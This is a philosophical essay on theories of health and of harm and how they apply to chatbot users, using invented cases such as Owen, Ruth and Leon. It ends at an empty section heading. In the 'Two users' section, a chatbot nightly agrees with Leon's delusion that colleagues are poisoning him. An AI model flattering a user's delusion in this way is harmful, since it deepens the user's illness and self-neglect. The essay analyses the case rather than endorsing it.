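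Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, proposed a rule for choosing reference classes that avoids value judgments. A group is a proper reference class if its shared features don't reduce its members' prospects of survival and reproduction below the species average. This rule excludes heavy drinkers. But Kingma (2012), in a reply with the same title, points out that men die younger than women in nearly all societies. Men would therefore fail to qualify as a reference class, at least on survival.

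Kingma shows what depends on the choice of reference classes by imagining a rival theory, identical to Boorse's except that it adds sexual orientation to the list. Under Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function among men in general. Boorse accepts this but insists that it doesn't make homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. Under the rival theory, a gay man functions normally for his class, so he is healthy. The biological facts about the man are the same under both theories, and no further biological fact determines which theory is correct.

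Kingma expects Boorse to answer that his classes are the ones that define health, and that other classes would define something else. Boorse has similarly argued that choosing to build a house of wood rather than concrete is a value judgment, but the concept of wood is not value-laden. Kingma accepts the reply but thinks it doesn't help Boorse much, because someone who asks whether he is ill wants to know which of the two concepts should apply to him.

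Her conclusion that the choice is "evaluative" goes a little further than her argument supports. If no fact determines the classes, people choose them, but they can choose for convenience or out of habit, without judging anything good or bad. To find out what guides the choice, we have to look at how doctors make it.

### Osteoporosis

Boorse replied that he is analysing the concept medicine already uses, and that rival concepts "exist only in the minds of philosophers". Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, quotes this remark and describes doctors who use a rival concept.

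Osteoporosis is a weakening of the bones that makes them break easily. Doctors diagnose it by scanning a patient's bone mineral density and converting the result into a T-score:

T = (patient's density − average density of young adults) ÷ standard deviation among young adults

The standard deviation measures how widely the young adults vary. Under the World Health Organization's 1994 definition, a patient within one standard deviation of the young average is normal. A patient between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations below the average has low bone mass, and a patient 2.5 or more below has osteoporosis. This threshold classified about 30 per cent of postmenopausal women as having osteoporosis.

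Under Boorse's first clause, we would compare each woman with others her age. Binney gives no count for that comparison, but we can estimate one. If bone density follows a bell curve within each age group, and the threshold stays at 2.5 standard deviations below the group's average, about 0.6 per cent of women will fall below it. Among 1,000 postmenopausal women, then, switching the comparison group from young adults to women their own age would reduce the number with osteoporosis from roughly 300 to roughly 6, without any change in their bones.

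Doctors prefer to compare patients with young adults because they want to predict fractures. Bone density falls with age, so a dangerously high risk of fracture is normal among old people, and comparing them with one another would hide it. In British figures that Binney cites, 28.7 per cent of people who break a hip die within a year. The T-score also lets doctors compare patients across machines. Scanners from different manufacturers give different readings for the same bone, so doctors score each patient against young adults scanned on the same device.

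In 2007 the World Health Organization went further and defined osteoporosis in men over 50 by comparison with white women in their twenties, a reference class that differs from these men in both age and sex. Men start with more bone than women, but at the same measured density the two sexes have about the same risk of fracture. Comparing older men with young men would therefore have meant diagnosing them at a lower risk than women, and many doctors thought that people with the same risk should get the same diagnosis.

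The 1994 report also considered basing the cutoff on people who were already ill, by setting it two standard deviations above the average bone density of patients with fractures. More recent methods estimate a patient's ten-year risk of fracture from density, age, smoking and other factors, but national bodies disagree about when to treat. An American foundation recommends treatment at a 20 per cent risk, whatever the patient's age. A British group set its threshold at the risk for a woman of the same age who has already had a fracture, which was 7 per cent at fifty and 34 per cent at ninety. It later capped the threshold at 20 per cent from the age of seventy, partly to spare old people scans that are costly and hard to arrange. Researchers in Lebanon proposed a threshold that stays fixed until seventy and then rises with age.

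Boorse recognises that osteoporosis is a problem for his account. One way out, Binney reports, is that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, only the decay of the previous one. There would then be biological grounds for comparing everybody with young adults. But this would also make the menopause a disease, and Boorse grants that medicine doesn't seem ready to call it one. This solution also wouldn't explain why doctors compare men with women.

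Boorse could also say that low bone density is only a risk factor, which doctors have carelessly reclassified as a disease. This objection has some merit, since low density makes a fracture more likely but isn't itself a fracture. Binney answers that fragile bone already does its job badly. And Boorse's best reason for using age, sex and species was that medicine uses them, so he can't dismiss medical usage too often when it conflicts with his theory. Osteoporosis alone doesn't refute a theory that fits thousands of other diseases. But it does show that when an ability declines gradually in nearly everyone, doctors choose the comparison that best predicts an outcome they want to prevent.

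A developer who wants a biological standard for social life would have to make the same choice of comparison group, with less evidence to guide it. Marta may have little company compared with other women of 52, and a normal amount compared with those who live alone. Doctors could check which comparison predicted broken hips, but the developer would first have to say which social outcome counts as the equivalent harm.

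### When most people have the disease

A theory that identifies health with typical functioning also has a problem when the typical person is ill. Boorse himself raised this problem, citing tooth decay, irritated lungs, hardened arteries and, in old men, enlarged prostates. Rakhra (2019) reports in *The dental anomaly* that 90 per cent of British adults have some form of tooth decay or gum disease.

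Boorse's first answer is that each body part must work as that part typically does. Even if most people have a decayed tooth, each decayed tooth is abnormal for its position as long as no particular tooth is decayed in most people. This doesn't work for damage spread evenly through an organ, as when polluted air irritates everybody's lungs. He therefore suggests extending the definition of disease to any limitation on functional ability that environmental agents cause, however common. He still cannot recognise a genetic disease that everyone has, and he is puzzled about ageing, which some medical authors treat as disease although it happens to everyone who lives long enough.

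The extension could matter a good deal for chatbots. Suppose that by 2050 most adults have confided in a chatbot every night since childhood, and the typical adult has become worse at getting through a quarrel with a friend. Under the original four clauses, they would all be healthy because their ability would be typical. With the extension, Boorse could treat the chatbot as an environmental agent that has limited their ability. But he would have to choose a comparison group, such as an earlier generation or people who had gone without chatbots, and then explain why the invention of writing didn't injure everyone's memory in the same way.

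### Wakefield and evolved functions

Jerome Wakefield, who writes mainly about mental disorder, tries to define disorder using both biology and values. *Defining mental disorder* (Varga, 2011) quotes his definition, the harmful dysfunction analysis, which sets two criteria. First, some internal mechanism must be unable to perform its natural function, meaning an effect that helps explain why the mechanism evolved. Second, the condition must harm the person or deprive them of a benefit, as judged by the standards of their culture.

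Of Wakefield's two conditions, dysfunction and harm, drapetomania fails the first, since nothing in a man who escaped from slavery had stopped working. A dysfunction that does no harm fails the second. Wakefield can recognise a disease that everybody has, because he defines a mechanism's function by its history, not by what is typical today. He still has to decide how badly a mechanism must work before it counts as having failed.

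The appeal to culture can produce odd results. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* (Maung, 2018) applies several theories to a woman who is physically unable to conceive. Boorse's theory classes her condition as a disease whether or not she wants children, and by the same reasoning a woman on the contraceptive pill has one too. By Wakefield's analysis, she probably has a disorder if her society prizes parenthood, even if she is glad not to have children. Critics also complain that a condition could be a disorder in one country and not in another.

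The factual condition depends on our knowing what a mechanism evolved to do, which is clearer for the heart than for attachment. Infants may cling to a caregiver because those who strayed were less likely to survive. Adult attachment may have kept two parents together, secured allies, or calmed people enough to sleep. Skeletons can show that someone lived long enough for a broken leg to heal, perhaps because somebody brought him food, but they don't show what either of them felt. How we describe the function of adult attachment matters when we judge attachment to a chatbot, which can't share the work of raising a child but may be rather good at calming someone down.

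Belief presents a similar difficulty. Natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, and true beliefs usually help with that, but not always. Someone who suspects poison in ten harmless meals and one poisoned one will outlive someone who trusts all eleven. Some unfounded suspicion could therefore be part of the mechanism working properly, and we have no record that shows how much. We can be more confident about extremes, because suspicion of food did not evolve to starve people who had safe food in front of them.

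A mechanism can also work as it evolved to and still harm the person who has it. *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual* (Altinok, 2024) describes the hypothesis, central to evolutionary medicine, that many diseases come from a mismatch between the way we live and the conditions our ancestors adapted to. For example, a taste for sugar that once helped people find ripe fruit now leads them to eat too much sugar. If attachment to a chatbot is like this, nothing inside the user has failed, so it isn't a disorder on Wakefield's analysis, however much it harms her.

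### Canguilhem, Cooper and Barnes

The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem thought of health as the capacity to set new norms for oneself when circumstances change, rather than as similarity to typical people. As Catita and colleagues explain, a healthy organism shapes its surroundings and doesn't just submit to them. A man who loses a leg and rebuilds his working day around a wheelchair may be healthy, while a man with two good legs may not be if he can manage only as long as nothing changes. An ill person also lives by norms but has lost the ability to adopt different ones.

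This fits the many different ways people live well and makes a person's own range of possible lives the baseline. But the range shrinks by degrees, and Catita and colleagues concede that any cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary and harder to use in law. We also need some idea of which possibilities matter, because everyone has something they can't adapt to.

Rachel Cooper, a normativist, argued in 2002 that a disease is a bad thing to have, that the person who has it is unlucky, and that doctors could treat it. The first condition excludes harmless abnormalities such as red hair, the second excludes unpleasant things that happen to everyone, and the third excludes misfortunes such as bankruptcy. Rakhra objects to the second, because people who eat sugar and don't brush their teeth can hardly call themselves unlucky when their teeth decay. The objection seems too strong, since it would also mean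 that a smoker's lung cancer is not a disease. But the second condition does have the problem that Kingma found in Boorse's account, which is that it needs a reference class. As Rakhra explains, Cooper considers people unlucky if they are worse off than most people of the same sex and age.

Elizabeth Barnes doubts that any single theory of health could succeed, though she doesn't conclude that health is unreal. In *Health Problems* (2023), she argues that we expect the word "health" to do too many different things. We want it to pick out something biological, to explain why illness makes lives go worse, to fit what being ill feels like, and to support claims about what a society owes its sick. A theory that does well at one of these tends to do badly at another. Boorse's theory accounts for the conditions listed in a medical textbook but leaves open why anyone should care about having one,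 while Cooper's explains why we care but is of little use to a pathologist studying livers.

Her scepticism is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because most decisions need only one of these things. Maung recommends that debates over public funding for infertility treatment focus on the harms of being unable to have a child, not on whether infertility is a disease. For most users, someone writing a safety policy can likewise consider harm without deciding whether the user has a disease.

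### Two users

Leon and Ruth are invented examples. Leon, 29, has falsely believed for two months that his colleagues are poisoning him. He eats only from tins he opens himself, has lost eight kilos and no longer goes to work. Every night he goes over the evidence with a chatbot, which agrees that it looks suspicious. Ruth, 41, has been in a romance with a chatbot for two years. She does her job, sleeps well, sees her friends on Sundays and isn't looking for anyone else. She says she is happy, and her friends, who were doubtful at first, believe her.

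Leon's condition is pathological under all of these theories, so a developer can call it that without first deciding which theory of health is right. His ability to judge threats and feed himself is far below that of other men his age, wherever the cut-off is set, and he would be normal only in a reference class of people with delusions like his. We don't know precisely what suspicion evolved to do, but his has failed by any plausible account, and people in few cultures would deny that hunger and terror have harmed him. He has, in a way, set himself a new norm, but he can no longer live by any other. Catita and colleagues mention a view of paranoia as a failure to correct one's own thinking, which describes him well. He is also badly off, unlucky and treatable. He would dispute the diagnosis, but he wouldn't claim to be enjoying his life.

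Boorse's theory gives no clear answer about Ruth until we know whether she has lost the ability to fall in love with a person or only prefers not to. If she still could but doesn't care to, nothing in her is functioning below normal. If two years with a partner who never sulks have left her unable to, she has a disease by Boorse's definition, because the change reduces her chances of having children. But the theory classes homosexuality as a disease by the same reasoning, which in both cases has little to do with whether the person's life is going badly.

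Wakefield's analysis depends on which account of attachment is true, and we don't know. Even if we knew that something had failed in Ruth, we would have to judge whether it harms her by her culture's standards, which have barely begun to form. China's rules and California's law already take different approaches. A follower of Canguilhem would want to see what happened if the company closed the service. Grief alone wouldn't show that anything was wrong with her, since widows grieve, but it would be worrying if after a year she still couldn't arrange her life in any other way. For Cooper, it matters whether the romance is a bad thing to have. Ruth thinks it isn't, and to overrule her we would need a standard of wellbeing that doesn't depend on her opinion.

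More biological evidence would help in Ruth's case, but it probably wouldn't settle the matter. If tests showed that she slept badly or could no longer read faces, we would have a reason to worry. But they could equally show that everything works, and her sister could still reasonably ask whether this is a good way to spend her forties.

Even the agreement about Leon covers only his condition, not the chatbot's effect on him. He may have been afraid of his colleagues for weeks before he first used the chatbot. To say that it harmed him, we need to know how he would have been without it, or with one that told him to see a doctor. We can't get that comparison from any theory of health.

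## Choosing what a harmed user is compared with

We may not need a standard of health to say that a chatbot harmed someone. Many philosophers instead judge harm by comparing the person's current state with another, such as their earlier state or the state they would otherwise be in now.

Owen is another invented user, and the numbers about him are invented too. Suppose we can rate his wellbeing from 0 to 10. In January, soon after his marriage ended, he was at 5 and started talking to a chatbot in the evenings. It is now June, and he is at 6. Without the chatbot, he would have been bored enough by March to join his brother's running club, and he would now be at 7. A better-designed chatbot would have persuaded him to join in February, and he would now be at 8. As with Marta, whether the chatbot harmed him depends on what we compare his current state with, but the numbers let us work out exactly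 what each account of harm implies.

### Before, otherwise, and bad in itself

On the *temporal* or *historical* account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before. This is the easiest comparison, because both states have existed and someone may have recorded them. But people's lives also change for other reasons. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) retells a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which a doctor treats a terminally ill patient whose suffering is getting worse. The treatment also hurts, but less than the untreated illness would have. The patient is worse off than before the treatment, but the doctor has clearly helped.

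On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not happened. The account gives the right answer about the doctor and explains why death can harm people who feel nothing afterwards, since they lose the life they would have had. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares the person's life with their life in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur, roughly the course of events most like the real one apart from that event.

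Two examples involving Batman raise problems for this account. In one, he dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account therefore seems to imply that the heart attack didn't harm him, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage. In the other example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him by merely failing to give him a present.

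Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss both examples in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who thought such problems were so serious that he called the concept of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. Both examples also apply to chatbots. A company whose chatbot encourages a delusion shouldn't escape blame because a rival's chatbot would have encouraged it too, and a company that doesn't offer free therapy hasn't thereby harmed everyone who would benefit from it.

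Some defenders of the counterfactual account accept that Batman harms Robin but give harm a smaller role in moral thinking. Neil Feit offers the most elaborate defence of this kind, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that it fails. The defence would also be awkward for lawmakers, who prohibit harm because they think it matters a good deal. A prohibition that covered every withheld present would be impossible to take seriously.

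The temporal account gives the expected answer in both Batman cases, since Batman was alive a moment earlier and Robin is no worse off than he was that morning. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version in which the event must also *cause* the person to be worse off, with the person's history as the baseline. Adding causation helps with the dying patient, because the illness causes most of the decline, but not with Owen, who hasn't declined at all. A temporal account can't count it as harm when a recovery should have gone further, which matters because many people start using a companion chatbot at a bad moment in their lives.

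A *non-comparative* account defines harm without comparing a person's condition to their past condition or to what would otherwise have happened. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman, for example, holds that to harm someone is to cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. This works well when every alternative was equally bad. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, but a non-comparative account still counts the bombing as harm because the drone killed them.

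The account works less well for people who are well off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. The thief seems to have harmed the winner, even though having half a jackpot isn't a bad state. To apply the account to Owen, we would have to decide whether being at 6 is bad in itself, which is close to the question about health that the comparison was meant to avoid.

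Saying that something caused harm also involves a comparison, because we usually find out whether a drug caused a rash by asking what would have happened without it. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* lists three ways philosophers have understood the "bad state" in causal accounts. It can be a state that is bad in itself, or it can be defined by comparison, either as worse than the person's earlier state or as one the person would have been better off without. The paper concludes that probably neither the counterfactual account nor the causal one is true.

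Richens and colleagues also discuss an *event-based* account, which defines harm as losing some quantity of a basic good, or being prevented from gaining one. On this account, we could call Marta's loss of her weekly card game with her neighbours a harm without settling whether her life as a whole got worse. But the account doesn't attribute the loss to anyone, so it treats a game that ended because of the chatbot the same as one that ended because a neighbour moved away.

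### Whether "harm" has a fixed comparison

Norcross thinks these accounts cannot be repaired, because there is no basic fact that an act harms a person, only facts about whether one act would leave that person better or worse off than another. His argument, as Eggleston presents it, starts from the phrase "if the act had not been performed", which we can read in three ways.

We could compare a person's situation with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, or if the agent hadn't been there. Norcross tests both comparisons with a device that has a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If nobody presses a button, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, button 98 reduces it slightly more, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it altogether. A visitor who is free to press any button presses 99. The victim is better off than if she had done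 nothing or stayed away, so on both comparisons she has benefited him. Norcross finds this absurd, because the visitor could have prevented all of his agony.

The remaining reading uses the closest possible world, where the agent does whatever they would most likely have done instead. Norcross imagines a basketball coach with a violent temper who chokes a woman because she irritated him, and who would have assaulted her even more badly if he hadn't been taking anger-management classes. On this reading, choking her was a benefit, and the worse a person's character is, the more easily their attacks count as benefits.

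Norcross concludes that the right comparison depends on the conversation. Suppose his father leaves him half an estate. If people are discussing his plans for the whole estate, which he would have inherited without a will, they can truly say that the will harmed him. If they are discussing how badly he treated his father, and the obvious alternative was to leave him nothing, they can truly say that the will benefited him.

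Eggleston gives up the closest-world reading but defends the other two. In his view, the person who presses 99 is monstrous but gives the victim a very small benefit, and we can condemn her strongly without calling the act a harm. He supports this by reversing the example. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, button 99 reduces it slightly, button 0 removes it, and Angela presses 99. If pressing 99 harms the victim in Norcross's case because a much better option was available, then by the same reasoning Angela benefits Vincent because a much worse option was available. But she has only taken away some of his pleasure. This seems right to me as a point about the examples, and it shows that an unused option doesn't by itself determine whether an act harms anyone.

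He also objects that, if Norcross is right, someone could truthfully say that they were correct yesterday to call an act harmful, and that the act was not harmful. Competent speakers know that "here" and "I" refer to different things when different people say them, but nobody seems to have noticed this about "harm".

That objection has less force against a written definition, which can state its comparison. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott defends a *contrastive* account, on which someone is harmed when one thing rather than another causes them to be worse off. On this account, the claim about Owen is that having this chatbot rather than no chatbot left him a point lower, which means the same in a courtroom as in a press release. Norcross's example of the will shows the practical risk of leaving the comparison unstated. If the comparison is whatever people are thinking about, a company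 can change the answer to whether Owen was harmed by getting them to think about loneliness.

Eggleston's readings are also hard to apply when a company has many competitors. If the company behind Owen's chatbot had never existed, he might have spent his evenings with a rival's chatbot and sunk to 4, in which case the company benefited him by two points. This is the same pre-emption problem as in the cannonball case. Daniel Immerman proposed his "worse than nothing" account to find a baseline that handles pre-emption, but Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that it fails when an agent does several things at once. Companies often do this. If one runs both a companion chatbot and a suicide helpline, imagining that it did nothing removes the helpline too, so we learn little about the chatbot.

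Adam Wingårdh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that counterfactual accounts of harm fail in ordinary cases as well as odd ones. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises his argument that in most standard cases it is neither true that the victim would otherwise have been better off nor true that he wouldn't have been. Whether Owen would have joined the running club, for example, may depend on whether his brother would have rung on a dry evening, and perhaps no fact settles that.

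Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, had already raised a similar problem from physics. If physical processes involve chance, almost anything could have happened had an event not occurred. On the standard approach to counterfactual claims, any event's value for a person would then range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They argue that the only way to avoid this is to ignore atypical scenarios. Somebody then has to decide which scenarios are typical, so a counterfactual baseline requires a judgment about what is normal.

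One response is to talk about probabilities instead of claiming that Owen would have been at 7. The computer scientists who have tried to write harm as a formula take this approach.

### Harm as a shortfall against a default action

Richens and colleagues start from a *structural causal model*, which is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on others and on background factors that the model doesn't explain. Using the model, they ask how the person would have fared under a *default* action, given everything that did happen. The harm of an action is the expected value of

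max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

Because of the "max", cases in which the default would have been worse count as benefit and contribute zero harm. The expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the action's average utility minus the default's.

Suppose that without the chatbot Owen would have had an even chance of being at 9 or at 5, which averages 7. With the chatbot he is at 6. The expected harm is half of 3, or 1.5, and the expected benefit is half of 1, or 0.5. The difference is still one point, as before, but we can now see that the chatbot removed both a chance of being better off and a chance of being worse off.

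The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Among 100 patients, the first treatment cures 60, and half of the remaining 40 recover by themselves, so 80 survive. The second also leaves 80 alive, so the two would seem equally good to anyone who looked only at survival.

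Compared with no treatment, though, the mild treatment harms nobody, because the 20 patients who die would have died anyway. The other treatment kills 20 patients through an allergic reaction that is unrelated to whether they would have recovered untreated, so about 10 of them would have lived without it. The formula therefore gives this treatment an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4, compared with 0 and 0.3 for the mild one. The difference in expected harm explains why doctors prefer the mild treatment.

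But if we make each treatment the default for judging the other, the difference disappears. Of the 20 patients who die under the mild treatment, 16 (80 per cent) have no allergy and would have survived the allergenic one. Of the 20 who die under the allergenic treatment, 16 (again 80 per cent) would have survived the mild one. Each treatment now has an expected harm of 0.16. The result changed because we changed the default, while the drugs and patients stayed the same.

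Richens and colleagues acknowledge that whoever applies the formula must supply the default, and they offer no general method for choosing it. If the default is leaving strangers alone, a bystander who doesn't treat a dying stranger has not harmed him. A doctor who withholds a treatment that the guidelines require has harmed her patient, because the default is giving it. Similarly, they say Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her own golf clubs, but she does if she works in a golf shop and keeps clubs he has already paid for. So we use an obligation to set the default, and the formula then measures the shortfall from it.

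To handle pre-emption, they count only some of the paths by which an action has its effects. If Alice robs Bob and Eve would otherwise have done it, they ignore Alice's effect on Eve and count Bob's direct loss. Yet they treat two stories with identical equations differently. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob and thereby stops a more effective thief from taking two, and they count the direct effect. In the other, she shoots him painlessly because someone is about to torture him to death, and they count the total effect. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has said how to choose the paths in general, and that the choice gives whoever builds the model a lot of freedom.

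The formula still has practical uses once we choose a default. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from trial data, with a zero dose as the default. Going slightly below the dose with the greatest average effect cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the average effect by only 2 per cent. They also prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that if an AI system's objective depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise, some change in circumstances will lead it to choose needlessly harmful actions. This applies even to objectives learned from user feedback. If Owen gives a pleasant evening's conversation a high rating, the rating shows that he liked it but contains no information about the running club.

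### Harm as falling below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing where Richens and colleagues use a default action. They call it the default utility, *d*, and measure utility on a scale from 0 to 1. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions, and *strictly* harms them if it also meets a third:

- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below *d*.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative action, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
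- H3: the alternative would not have led to something worse than the actual outcome.

The test for causation in H2 lets us change the action while holding other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and take away the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and it harmed him if *d* is the utility of being alive.

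Beckers and colleagues deal with the golf clubs by choosing the default, *d*. Robin has no reason to expect clubs, so the default is having none, and H1 fails. If he had caddied for Batman for years and received a new set every season, the default would be having them, and Batman would harm him by not giving him a set. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one. They say reasonable people can disagree about the default, and they regard this as a strength of the definition because it shows where the disagreement lies.

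The list of alternatives matters as much as *d*. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and will hit it in eight seconds. It could alert the driver, Bob, but its standard allows him ten seconds to react, so it steers into the safety fence instead and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him more. If *d* is set at no injury and the model includes only steering and doing nothing, the car harms Bob but doesn't strictly harm him. Bob says that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If we add that option and believe him, the car strictly harmed him. An engineer who leaves a safer design out of the list of options can therefore make a harmful action look protective.

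Each group criticises the other's default. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, terrible reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, she has done no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that an action does no harm compared with itself, and that the sensible default here is no treatment. They also point out that a default utility can hide harm to people who are doing well. If Alice steals Bob's money and a colleague replaces it, Bob is back at the level he expected, so H1 fails and, on that account, the theft didn't harm him. The same would be true of a chatbot user whose friends make up for her bad evenings so that she never falls below *d*.

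I think both criticisms are fair and have the same cause. Each definition needs someone to supply a baseline, either a number or an action, and gives silly results when they choose it badly. The prose accounts left this baseline partly implicit in phrases such as "better off". The formal accounts improve on this by giving it a symbol, but no theorem determines its value.

### Later definitions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adopts the idea of a default utility for safety specifications and describes it as the expected or "normal" utility in a given situation. Someone who turned to comparisons to avoid deciding what is normal would still have to decide it here, with even less guidance than doctors have about what bone density is normal.

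Other researchers set a more definite comparison. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert working alone with the same expert using an AI system. The definition by Richens and colleagues would start from a system already in use and consider how the expert would have done without it. The later paper instead starts from the expert working alone and considers what the system would change, so people can make the comparison before they deploy the system. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) sorts mistakes by the same comparison. If a clinician using an AI image reader misses a cancer, that is a counterfactual error only if she would have found the cancer by herself. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise defines an AI agent's expected harm relative to a baseline decision, which it takes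 as given.

Harm to individuals is also hard to estimate, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it. A trial of either treatment from the earlier example would show that 50 per cent of untreated patients survive and 80 per cent of treated ones do. These figures fit both a treatment that kills none of the people who would have lived and one that kills 20 in every 100. We know the allergenic treatment is worse only because we know how it kills. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a reply to this way of defining harm, notes that such data give only upper and lower bounds on the harm.

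The same paper objects that counting the people who do worse can rank three treatments in a circle. For example, three equal groups of users might do best with different chatbot designs. The first group does best with A, then B, then C; the second with B, then C, then A; and the third with C, then A, then B. Replacing A with B would leave two-thirds of users worse off, and so would replacing B with C, or C with A. By this count, making the three changes in order harms most users each time, even though the last change restores the original design.

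The alternative in the paper is *interventionist* harm, which compares average utilities and so can't produce a circular ranking. It also avoids Wingårdh's problem, because it doesn't depend on what would have happened to any particular person. But the mild and the allergenic treatment have the same average, so on this definition neither is more harmful. Anyone who thinks the difference between them is real has to believe that there are facts about which patients would have lived. Such facts are easy to believe in for allergies, but harder for whether Owen's brother would have rung on an evening in March, so claims about social harm should probably rest more on averages and probabilities than on individual verdicts.

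*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm without a default, by comparing two actions. A person is harmed if they do worse under the action that is better on average. The harm rate is the proportion of people harmed in this way, and it can be high even when the average gain is large, if people respond very differently. If a chatbot helped most users but badly hurt some, the harm rate would include those who were hurt, while an average might hide them. Anyone using this definition still has to choose which two actions to compare.

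### Owen's verdicts

The accounts disagree about Owen even though they all use the same invented numbers.

| Account | What his 6 is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 5, in January | No harm; he is a point better off |
| Counterfactual | 7, without the chatbot | Harm of 1 |
| Non-comparative | A level below which life is bad | Harm only if the level is above 6 and the chatbot keeps him under it |
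| Norcross | Whatever the conversation makes relevant | Worse than no chatbot or a better one; no further fact |
| Eggleston | 7, if the company's absence means no chatbot | Harm of 1 |
| Richens and colleagues | The default action | Harm of 1 if the default is no chatbot, 2 if it is the better design, 0 if it is this chatbot |
| Beckers and colleagues | The default utility, plus a better alternative | Harm if the default is above 6 (0.6 on their scale) |

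If Owen were at 3 in June, most of these accounts would agree. At 6 the choice decides the matter, so it needs reasons.

### What speaks for each comparison

The comparison with no AI suits a user deciding whether to download an app and a government deciding whether to ban it. It also matches the ordinary view that a product harmed you if you would have been better off without it. Its weakness is that people would do different things without AI. Marta would have watched television, Owen would have gone running, and someone else would have used a rival product or drunk alcohol. The comparison also sets a very low bar when a user has nobody to talk to. A chatbot could keep her from making friends for years and still leave her better off than silence would have.

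A search engine is a sensible comparison for questions of fact, because many people would otherwise have used one. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer. The harm depends on whether a search would have led her to a better answer, and whether she would have believed it. The comparison is much less useful for companionship, because few people who tell a chatbot about their divorce every night would otherwise have told a search engine.

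Comparing the chatbot with a human sets a higher standard, and seems fair when a company advertises its product as a therapist or a friend, or when users give up human help to use it. We then have to say which human, since most users don't have access to a good therapist at three in the morning. Doing worse than one would have with a competent professional also differs from doing worse because the professional broke the rules. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that "first, do no harm", understood as a duty to give a due standard of care, differs from avoiding counterfactual harm. For example, a therapist can meet that standard and still leave a patient worse off than he would have been without her, or fall short of it without harming him.

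Developers have good practical reasons to compare a new model with the previous one. They can give both models the same conversations, and they control which one people get. But the comparison assumes that the earlier model was acceptable. It can also miss a slow decline. If each of ten versions left users 0.2 points lower and the developer ignored drops under 0.3, every version would pass and users would end up two points down. Keeping a fixed early version as a second comparison would reveal the decline.

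Comparison with a feasible safer design fits a developer's choices best, since the developer is deciding between designs, not between a chatbot and a running club. It also captures what is wrong with pressing button 99. But a slightly better design is nearly always imaginable, so without limits on what is feasible, almost every chatbot would count as harming its users. "Feasible" has to mean something like a design that the company knew of, could have afforded and could have released at the time. Even then, Eggleston's view of the buttons suggests that falling short of the best option is a different kind of fault from harm. For Owen, I would count the one point he lost compared with having no chatbot as harm, and report the second point, between 7 and 8, as an avoidable loss.

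There are exceptions, for the same reason that the clerk in the golf shop harms the customer who has already paid. If the company has told Owen that its chatbot will encourage him to see people, or if the law requires it to, he was owed the better design, and the default moves to 8. In other cases, the comparison should depend on the decision the definition is for, and the definition should state the comparison. For example, "leaves users worse off than they would be without the product" states a comparison that critics can dispute, while "leaves users worse off" doesn't.

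None of this explains how anyone knew that Owen was at 6. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that a counterfactual definition of harm is not neutral between theories of wellbeing, although it seems to need only the words "better off". Owen likes his evenings with the chatbot and might rate them higher than the running club he never joined. If so, the 7 depends on someone's view of what is good for him.

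## Choosing a standard of wellbeing when the AI can change the user

Anyone who rates Owen's wellbeing at 6 out of 10, or thinks it would otherwise have been 7, has to explain what the scale measures. Suppose that in January he badly wanted to see his old friends again, most of whom he had lost touch with during his marriage. By June he no longer wants to. He talks to the chatbot for three hours a night, says he is content, and finds the thought of a noisy pub tiring. Whether we judge that he is doing well depends partly on our theory of wellbeing and partly on how much we trust contentment that the chatbot helped produce.

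*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) sorts theories of wellbeing into four families. Wellbeing may be happiness, getting what one wants, having certain things that are good for people whether or not they want them, or, for perfectionists, exercising human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom.

### What the scale could measure

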